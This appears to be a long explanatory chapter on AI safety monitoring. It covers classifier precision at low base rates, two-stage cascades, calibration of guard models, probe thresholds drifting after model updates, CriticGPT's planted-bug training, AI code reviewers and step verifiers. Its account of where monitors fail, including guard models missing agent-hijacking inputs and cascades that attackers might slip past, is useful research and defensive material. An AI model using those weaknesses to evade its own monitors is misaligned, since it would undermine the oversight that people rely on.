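The true base rate and recall are unknown, so this example assumes that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 95/595, or about 16%.

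It helps to write the same rule in odds:

odds that a flag is right = b/(1 − b) × r/f.

Before a flag, the odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-alarm rate, r/f = 0.95/0.0005 = 1,900. This gives odds of 0.19, or about 5 false flags for every correct one. Perfect recall would raise precision only from about 16% to about 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 28%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about the base rate, here roughly one in 10,000.

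*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three pools of data. Its precision was 100% in the pool where all cases were positive, 91% where 82% were positive, and 18.3% where 10.5% were positive. The last figure is close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule had predicted.

A detector can rank cases well and still give mostly false flags. Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879. But when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard. An overall false-alarm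 rate can hide this kind of variation, including differences between groups of speakers.

Whether 16% precision is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that more false alarms may be justified when a flag prompts a phone call to confirm a large money transfer than when it blocks routine calls. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, which raises the base rate among the cases the classifier judges.

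Low base rates also change which classifier is best. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested detectors of unsafe text and invented facts with and without reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at the very low false-alarm rates that large services need, detectors had better recall without it.

### Why the first stage can raise more false alarms

The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. That is 55,000 requests per million, of which at most 100 are harmful at the assumed base rate. If the probe refused all of them, it would block about 54,900 harmless requests, some 110 times as many as in the worked example. Because it only passes them on, users will rarely notice more than a short delay, and the main drawback is the extra computation needed to run the stronger classifier on 5.5% of traffic.

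The false-alarm rates of the two stages multiply. If the probe sends 5.5% of harmless requests to the second stage, and the second stage refuses 0.9% of those based on the final score, the system refuses about 0.05% of harmless requests. The 0.9% rate is harder to achieve than it would be on harmless requests in general, because the ones that reach the second stage are those that look suspicious.

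The recall of the two stages also multiplies. If the probe forwards 99% of harmful requests and the final score catches 96% of those, overall recall is about 95%. The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms, but it never receives the harmful requests that the probe misses. This is a good reason to give the probe a low threshold and accept more false alarms.

The cost works out as

total cost = C₁ + eC₂,

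where C₁ and C₂ are the costs per request of the two stages and e is the share of requests passed on. In the version with a small classifier in front, C₁ was about a third of C₂ and e was about 10%, so the total was about 0.43C₂, more than three quarters of it spent on screening. With a probe, C₁ is almost zero and e is 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055C₂. This is an eighth as much, which matches the reported saving.

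In the earlier experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even though a weaker classifier did the screening. They think this is because the two classifiers made different errors. The weaker one cleared many harmless texts that the stronger one would have wrongly flagged, but cleared few harmful ones. They warn that the benefit may not hold against people who try to get past the first stage.

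### Whether a score means what it appears to mean

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often texts with those scores are harmful. For example, of the texts it gives a 90% chance of being harmful, 90% should be harmful. A calibrated classifier can still fail to rank harmful texts above harmless ones. If it gave every text a score equal to the base rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding which texts to block.

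Researchers commonly measure calibration by the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the verdicts into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of verdicts in group k and N is the total. A classifier that claims 95% confidence in every verdict and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15.

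Calibration matters when an operator wants to weigh harms against each other. If a false alarm does F units of harm and a miss does M, flagging makes sense when the probability that the material is harmful is above F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1%. But this works only if about 1% of the material the classifier scores at 1% is harmful.

A change in the base rate alone can ruin a classifier's calibration. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on training data that is half harmful, like the 70,000 prompts described earlier. A score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in use, the correct odds are 99 × 1/9,999, or about 0.01, so the same score means a probability of about 1%. This assumes that harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*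 (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, explains that an operator who knows the new base rate can correct every score this way. The survey adds that calibration tends to get worse faster than accuracy when the data change, and cites work in which as few as 50 labelled examples from the new data restored most of the lost calibration.

### Guard models on unfamiliar data

Several developers release *guard models*, classifiers that others can download and put around their own systems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of 13 of them, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven test sets held out from LLaDA-Guard's training. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 for LLaDA-Guard to 0.26 for a small version of Granite Guardian. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best on average at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but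 its ECE was 0.14, and it made more errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. A model's calibration can also vary widely between datasets. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.02 on one set of answers and 0.27 on another.

Lek and colleagues argue that guard models can rely on a telltale phrase and ignore the rest of the text because they are usually trained to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". When the researchers revealed prompts a little at a time, many guard models rated the prompt as almost certainly unsafe as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, and the small Granite Guardian flagged 72%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but it was less accurate than the leading models on most of the mixed test sets.

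Another of their tests is relevant to Anthropic's decision to judge answers together with questions. The researchers attached the same harmless answer to a safe question and then to an unsafe one, in 250 pairs, and asked each guard model to judge only the answer. When the question was unsafe, Qwen3Guard flagged the answer in an additional 42% of cases, and LLaDA-Guard in an additional 6%. A question can help a classifier interpret an answer, but it can also make the classifier flag a harmless answer, such as a refusal.

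LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and compares the two. The comparison plays the same role as r/f in the odds formula. This method gave better classifications than asking the same trained model for a one-word verdict, which supports the researchers' explanation. However, they were testing their own product. Its probabilities also assume that harmful and harmless texts are equally common, so in most services it would need the base-rate correction too.

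In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three guard models on 13 public datasets. On average across the datasets, the models missed between 46% and 59% of harmful inputs and flagged between 6% and 10% of harmless ones. Several of the datasets contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, which may be quite different from what these models learned to recognise. The inputs are also unlike everyday traffic, so the false-alarm rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. If a model did flag 6% of harmless requests there, and one request in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in a thousand of its flags would be correct.

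Faulkner and colleagues also trained second models to estimate whether each of a guard's decisions was correct. On datasets not used in training, even the best-calibrated model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.21. The models could still usefully rank decisions from more to less reliable. An operator could therefore use them to choose which decisions to send to a stronger critic, but could not rely on the stated probabilities.

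### When the guarded model changes

Anthropic chooses a classifier's threshold by the refusal rate it produces, so the scores don't need to be calibrated probabilities. However, the method requires harmless texts to keep getting the same scores as when the developers chose the threshold. A probe's scores are especially likely to change because its inputs are the activations of the model it guards, and companies update their models often.

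Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on public models. They trained a probe on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. The worst case was an update of Mistral-7B from a raw text predictor to a version that follows instructions. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even though many more harmless prompts exceed the threshold. In the worked example above, a fifteenfold rise in false alarms would cut precision from 16% to just over 1%.

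The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and stayed within a factor of two in seven. In the remaining one, a later update of Mistral-7B, it fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but recall also fell, from 74% to 37%. Lower recall is probably more dangerous than extra false alarms, because users complain about refusals but not about misses. Eight of those ten comparisons were among the nine in which the original model was a raw text predictor. In the other nine, which mostly started from models that already followed instructions, six stayed within a factor of two. The two groups also differed in data and input format, so the kind of update may not be the cause. Shire and Kim make no claim about any company's deployed system.

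An operator who has kept a set of harmless prompts can fix this easily by running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold, which requires no new labels. Doing so brought the false-alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. In the worst case, recall rose from 40% before the update to 79% after it with the old threshold, but was 35% with the new one. The apparent improvement had come entirely from flagging more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

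## Models that write out what is wrong

An operator can learn from a classifier's score that a text is probably bad, but not what is wrong with it or where. A critic model describes the fault in words, so a person or another model can check the claim. This only helps if the critic can describe the faults it detects and doesn't invent too many. OpenAI researchers have published work on both problems since 2022.

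### Noticing a flaw and naming it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Each model also learned to predict whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique of it, so the critiques never came from a weaker model than the one that detected flaws. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is set in a video game.

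The researchers tested whether a model that can tell an answer is flawed can also explain why. They had each model write two answers to a question, then chose between them by two methods. One method kept the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the other, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious fault. People then rated the answers each method had kept. On one scale, a random choice wins 50% of comparisons with an ordinary answer from the same model, and a perfect choice among N answers wins at most 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two answers.

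Choosing summaries by their predicted probability of a flaw gave better results than choosing them by critiques. The models' yes-or-no predictions therefore contained information missing from their critiques. This difference stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary for general readers, concluded that models detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

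The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but choosing by critiques worked better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The method favours critiques, since a model can guess at a fault and lose little if the judge rejects the guess. That makes the gap on summaries more surprising, but the model may not have detected faults that it then failed to report. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a particular worker's writing style and predict a flaw because that worker's answers often have one, in which case it would have no specific fault to describe.

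The critiques still helped people find flaws. In a separate experiment, some workers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and others looked for faults with or without eight critiques from a model. With the critiques, the share who found the intended flaw rose from 27% to 45%. The workers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults reported with help to be valid, against 73% without help, so the workers looking for faults were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. But summaries are easy to check, and even with the critiques, workers missed more than half of the intended flaws.

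More recent models also differ in how well they detect flaws and how well they name them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the first error. The best model on this test named the first error in 69% of flawed solutions.

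Their hardest test used arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as an argument that a faulty program fails because of a fault it doesn't have. The best model explained what was wrong with the argument in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. Some cases may have no single right answer, since the experts often disagreed with one another. The result still matters for models that write critiques, because they can make the same mistake. Anyone who checks only the verdict will count such a critique as a success, but a programmer who follows it will fix the wrong thing.

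### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written. Their critic, CriticGPT, was based on GPT-4. Given a question and an answer, it wrote comments, each attached to a quote from the answer.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code works out the full path of the requested file and uses `startswith` to check that it begins with "/safedir". But "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also begins that way, and it lies in a different directory. CriticGPT quotes the line, explains that someone could exploit it with a similarly named directory, and recommends a command that compares whole directory names. A programmer who had missed the problem can confirm it in a minute.

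OpenAI trained CriticGPT by reward, which requires people to judge which critiques are good. This is difficult with ordinary code. A contractor may be unable to verify an obscure claim, or may not notice that a critique has left out the most serious bug. Many answers also have no serious bug to find. The researchers therefore began by paying contractors to plant faults:

1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug and describes it as if they had found it during a review. One edit, for example, changed a function that makes n separate lists so that it returned the same list n times, and any change to one list would then change them all.
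2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. If the critic catches the bug too easily, the contractor makes it harder to find.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one based on their own description. They rate whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it was comprehensive, whether it contained invented or trivial faults, and how helpful it was overall.
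4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and OpenAI uses its scores to train the critic.

Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even on bugs that nobody had planted. However, GPT-4 rather than people did the rating in that comparison.

### Trading length against invented faults

A model that writes critiques catches more bugs when it makes more claims, but it also invents more, much like a classifier with a lower threshold. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more of the planted ones.

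They controlled the trade-off with a search. For each piece of code, CriticGPT produced 28 sample critiques, and the search forced it to quote passages and comment on them. The researchers then picked the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a number that the operator can adjust. Suppose that a critique with two comments gets a score of 2.0 and one with five comments gets 1.4. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the long one wins. An operator can therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious without training it again. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

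Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software library. McAleese and colleagues accept that better reviewers could probably beat CriticGPT.

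Neither set of bugs is typical. Contractors designed the planted bugs to be hard to find. The natural bugs came from answers in which a person had already pointed out a clear fault, so they were the kind that people notice. Neither set includes the natural bugs that everybody overlooked, which are the ones a company would most want to find.

CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques, but still many more than people did. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit, delete or add to them. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They also included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's did. These contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mainly removed false alarms and found few of the bugs CriticGPT had missed. This would make sense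 if confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer together with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The difference probably overstates the critic's effect on reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The researchers did not test whether a generator trained on ratings made with the critic's help would write better code.

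### Real and artificial mistakes as training data

Paying programmers to plant bugs is expensive, and it is cheaper to have a program insert errors by fixed rules. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared critics trained on such inserted errors with critics trained on errors a model really made. These errors occur when a model miscopies data from a table or leaves out a row. For example, a model answering a question about Olympic silver medals mistook the Soviet Union's seven gold medals for silver ones.

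Both critics started from Qwen3-4B, a small model. For the first, the researchers collected answers by a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 label the parts that misread the table. For the second, they took correct answers and created a mismatch in one of four ways: replacing a value with one from another row, replacing a value with one from another column, deleting the table row that the answer relied on, or removing one item from a list in the answer. They kept an artificial error only if Qwen3-8B then reached a different final answer.

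The critic trained on real errors had an average F1 score of 78.2%, against 69.5% for the original Qwen3-4B. Half of the test cases contained an error, so a critic that flagged everything would score 66.7%, only slightly below the original model. The critic trained on artificial errors improved mainly on the dataset or the generator that its training data came from. It often did worse than the original model on financial tables and on answers by another model, Llama 4 Scout. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the artificial errors.

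Sonnet also labelled the test cases, so the critic trained on Sonnet's labels may have had an advantage unrelated to finding real errors. However, human annotators agreed with about 93% of Sonnet's labels on a sample of 100. When the researchers had generators rewrite any passage the critic flagged, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of table questions rose from 55% to 62%, while Qwen3-8B gained about one percentage point on the same questions.

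This result doesn't contradict the experience with CriticGPT, whose contractors used their judgement to make each bug plausible and hard to detect. The rules for tables kept producing the same four kinds of mismatch. Planted faults are also most useful where nobody can label the real ones reliably. In the table study, the critic could learn from real errors that a stronger model had labelled with the help of a known answer. For open-ended code, OpenAI's alternative was critiques that contractors struggled to compare.

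### A reviewer that can run the code

CriticGPT handled only short pieces of code. Professional programmers mostly review *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a larger program. A change can look correct by itself and still break something elsewhere. For example, if a programmer changes a function to expect milliseconds instead of seconds, the edited lines may be correct while other files still pass it seconds.

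*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., December 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained to find problems in code. It is part of Codex, the company's coding system, and its underlying model also writes code. The reviewer can search all of a project's files and run code to test a suspicion. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it received only the changed lines. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

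OpenAI gave up some of its reviewer's recall for higher precision, because programmers who get too many false alarms will stop using a reviewer, however many bugs it can catch. A project can change this balance with written instructions on how much to report, from only critical bugs the reviewer is certain about to everything it can find. To train its code generators, OpenAI uses separate checkers that favour recall.

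### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether the reviewer should make a comment. The expected value of a comment is

pS − V − (1 − p)F,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is correct, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage from a false alarm. The programmer has to pay V in either case.

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, that checking takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 20. The expected value is then 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p), or 80p − 30 minutes, which is zero at p = 0.375. If the comment has an even chance of being correct, it saves 10 minutes on average, and at a probability of one in four it loses 10. In general, the break-even probability is

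p* = (V + F)/(S + F).

If checking uses no resources, this threshold becomes F/(S + F), the same as for a classifier that weighs false alarms against misses. The threshold is higher when checking does use resources.

The threshold p* depends heavily on how much time the comment could save. With the same V and F, a bug that would waste ten hours is worth mentioning at a probability of about 5%. If correcting a typo would save five minutes, p* is 1.2, so even a comment that is certainly correct does more harm than good. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in the comments of a private research notebook.

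It is easy to underestimate how long checking takes. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong and only found to be right after an hour's work. If V is 60 minutes in the example instead of 10, the break-even probability rises to 1. A reviewer that explains a fault clearly, or supplies a short test that triggers it, lowers V and can therefore report less certain faults.

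To apply the rule, the reviewer needs a calibrated estimate of p, and someone has to guess how harmful each kind of error is. OpenAI calls its own balance "an opinionated guess". The rule also treats each comment separately, but a programmer who has just read five false alarms may skip the sixth comment. F should therefore include the value of later correct comments that go unread.

### OpenAI's figures

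Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. The author changes the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The researchers take these rates as evidence that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code written by its own underlying model.

The rates are an imperfect measure of precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or accept a wrong one because the change seems harmless. People may also care less about code they did not write, which could explain some of the difference. Neither rate measures recall, because bugs the reviewer never commented on don't affect them.

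To study recall, the researchers limited the tokens (word fragments) the reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had needed. More tokens mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. It consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code also fell faster as the token limit was lowered. So checking can take far fewer tokens than writing, but the difference is smaller for code from the same model.

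These figures all come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements on its private code. The test set contains only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and a person had confirmed, so recall measures how many of one AI reviewer's discoveries another can repeat on a smaller budget. If both miss the same kind of bug, recall could be perfect even though that bug gets through every time. New discoveries also don't count towards the score, since somebody would have to check them first.

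### Tests by other groups

Several groups tested code reviewers in 2026, with very different results. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) takes problems that human reviewers raised in real pull requests and turns them into automated tests. A review tool comments on the original code, a separate coding agent revises the code in response, and the tests run on the revised version. Current tools identified only about 40% of the problems. This method avoids arguments about whether two comments mean the same thing, but a good comment can fail if the coding agent handles it badly. Problems that no test can express, such as a confusing name, are also hard to include.

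Human reviews make an incomplete answer key. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report that each time experts went through the same 50 pull requests again, they found real problems that earlier rounds had missed, with no sign that the list was nearly complete. Their final list had 136 problems. Six of these were missed by all 20 review tools, while three or more tools agreed on each of 41 groups of concerns not on the list. A test scored against such a list counts a tool's report of a real but unlisted problem as a false alarm.

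Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured whether programmers acted on comments from 18 tools, across about 500,000 public pull requests. A language model compared each comment with the changes that followed. More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, so the standard scores exclude them. Experts agreed with the language model 86% of the time on a sample of 125 comparisons.

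In another sample, experts reviewed 150 comments without seeing how the programmers had responded, and judged that 60.7% described real problems. If each comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20, comments of this quality are worth reading when catching a real problem saves more than about 29 minutes on average. Tools whose comments programmers acted on more often also tended to do better with the experts (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools), which moderately supports using programmers' reactions to measure precision.

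The method works less well for recall. The researchers take the problems that programmers fixed after the review and define recall as the share of them that the tool had mentioned, which leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. Rankings by precision agreed fairly well with those from the expert list, but rankings by F1, which includes recall, did not. The study is also not completely independent, since two of its authors work for Greptile and Augment, which sell code review tools.

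The lowest scores come from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which studied instruction files, the plain-language documents that tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. A faulty instruction can affect everything the agent does there, and no compiler or test suite will reject it. One file told agents to use a version of a programming language that did not yet exist. The researchers collected and validated 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised in 468 pull requests, then ran three AI reviewers, including a later version of OpenAI's Codex reviewer, on nearly all of these pull requests. The tools recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns.

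Human reviewers often objected that an instruction was false, incomplete, out of date or unnecessary, while AI reviewers commented more on structure. Yang, He and Zhou conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that require judgement, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. The pull requests contained about four concerns each, so a tool that made one correct comment per pull request could have recovered at most 24%. A reviewer tuned to report only serious bugs may not mention a badly worded instruction that it could have criticised if asked. The researchers also switched off web access to stop the tools from looking up the original reviews, which made it harder to check statements about outside software. Even so, most of these pull requests also changed ordinary files, and a team that runs a standard AI review on one can't assume that the reviewer has checked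 the instructions in it.

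## Verifiers that score answers and reasoning steps

Verifiers score an answer, or each step towards it, by estimating how likely it is to be correct. An operator who has sampled a hundred solutions to one problem can use these scores to keep the best, without having to read a written critique of each.

### Three ways to score one solution

A teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 15 pencils and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. How many does each class get? The correct answer is 11, but a generator writes:

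1. 4 × 12 = 48 pencils.
2. 48 − 15 = 36 pencils left.
3. 36 ÷ 3 = 12 pencils for each class.

An *answer verifier* reads the whole solution and gives a single score for the chance that the answer, 12, is right, say 0.2. The score doesn't show where the mistake is.

A *step verifier* scores each line of a solution, for example 0.99, 0.05 and 0.60. The low second score points to the mistake. The third is hard to interpret because the division is correct (36 ÷ 3 = 12), but 36 is the wrong number to divide. Multiplying the three scores gives about 0.03 for the whole solution.

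A *reasoning verifier* writes out a check before it gives a score. It might write that 48 minus 10 is 38 and 38 minus 5 is 33, so step 2 is wrong. This takes more computation, but the verifier can redo the subtraction instead of judging the step by how it looks.

If the third line had been 36 ÷ 3 = 11, the two mistakes would have cancelled out and the final answer would have been right. This is a problem for answer verifiers, which usually learn from labels that depend only on the final answer.

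### Labels for answers and labels for steps

OpenAI built an influential early answer verifier for school word problems like the one above. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the labels. On new problems, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system kept the one the second model scored highest. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

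Two of their observations were early signs of later difficulties. With a 6-billion-parameter model, results improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to about 400, then got worse, probably because a long enough search turns up wrong solutions that fool the verifier. A small verifier also worked well with a large generator, so the researchers suspected that the verifier was often using rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

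Two years later, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect step in each solution. The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that the current verifier had rated highly, because each contained at least one step the verifier had misjudged. A solution's score was the product of its step scores, as in the pencil example.

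When this verifier chose among many solutions from a GPT-4 model, the system solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an answer verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical ones, and the verifier trained on step labels did better again. But they graded every test by the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancelled out still counted as a success.

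Multiplying step scores also penalises long solutions. Five steps that each score 0.98 give 0.90, while thirty such steps give 0.55.

Because human labels are expensive, many developers generate step labels automatically, for example by measuring how often solutions that continue from a step reach the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues object in *Hard2Verify* (2025) that this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on automatic labels did very poorly at locating mistakes, and a model with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result.

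Verifiers may need fewer labels for individual reasoning steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that is rewarded only when its verdict on the whole solution is right. Checking the steps accurately makes a right verdict more likely, so this training also improves the verifier's judgement of steps.

### Finding the first wrong step

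*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the standard test of step checking. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school level to olympiads. A verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Later steps don't count because they may be valid operations on a wrong number, such as dividing 36 by 3 when the 36 is itself an error.

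Three experts had to agree on each label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases hardest to judge. Among solutions with a correct final answer, a wrong step appeared in 3.5% of those to school problems and 51.8% of those in the hardest set. These solutions came from open models of 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but labels based on final answers are clearly least reliable on hard problems.

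ProcessBench's F1 score differs from the one in earlier sections. It is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on fully correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, where it must identify the step that contains the error. A verifier that approves everything therefore scores zero.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step verifier, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, a test that Pandit and colleagues built in 2025. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which people spent over 500 hours labeling. GPT-5 was best at finding the first mistake, scoring 69.7, though it had written some of the solutions itself. Scores may be lower on Hard2Verify because its problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, most questions ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, and a step without sufficient justification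 counts as wrong.

Other successors extend the task beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and four sciences, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers the actions of agents that use tools.

A verifier can identify the wrong step in a solution without understanding the mistake. In one case from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic correctly identified step 2 as the error in a counting problem but then changed the answer to 22 handshakes, when the correct number was 12. The researchers therefore also required a valid correction. The mathematics system DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further by using a second verifier to check the first.

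### The tendency to approve

Many verifiers fail because they approve almost everything. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracies on correct and flawed solutions averaged 49.4%, but its F1 was only 2.5. Together, these figures imply that it was about 98% accurate on one group and 1% on the other. The 1% must be for the flawed solutions, because Pandit and colleagues report that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct.

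The tendency varies between models. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that on the school problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 98% of correct solutions and 46% of flawed ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 79% and 81%. In some of its failures on flawed solutions, Qwen may have detected a mistake but named the wrong step. With agents, even the strongest models in *AgentProcessBench* gave the label "correct" too often.

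A verdict on the final answer avoids the complication of naming the right step. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (December 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a short critique and a verdict after each step of its own solutions. They first had it imitate about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. After this stage, the model wrote critiques in the right form but missed most of its wrong answers. It recognized 98.8% of its correct answers as correct but only 11.4% of its wrong ones as wrong. It judged 4% of its answers wrong, when 27% actually were.

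The next stage trained the model with rewards. One version rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. The other also rewarded the model for correctly judging its final answer, and this extra reward affected only the critiques.

| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating critiques | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Then rewards for answers and format | 95.7% | 21.2% |
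| Then also a reward for right verdicts | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The reward for verdicts doubled recall, but false alarms rose from 4.3% to 10.2% of correct answers. The model also got better at judging steps, although this stage used no step labels. It rejected 57% of the steps that GPT-5-mini labelled wrong, up from 32% without that reward.

The improvement is modest. If 28% of answers are wrong, close to the share in these samples, then about 26% of the answers the model approves are wrong after the imitation stage and about 20% after the full training. Writing critiques did not help the model solve problems, since it got 48.4% right with them and 48.5% without them. Xu and colleagues tested only one small model, trained once.

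### Sampling many answers and keeping one that passes

A common way to use a verifier is to sample answers to a problem until one passes. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right, t the share of right answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. (Here f is the rate of misses. In the earlier formula for precision, it was the rate of false alarms.) By Bayes' rule, which also gave that formula, the accuracy of accepted answers is

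pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some answer passes the verifier, but it does not make a passing answer more likely to be right.

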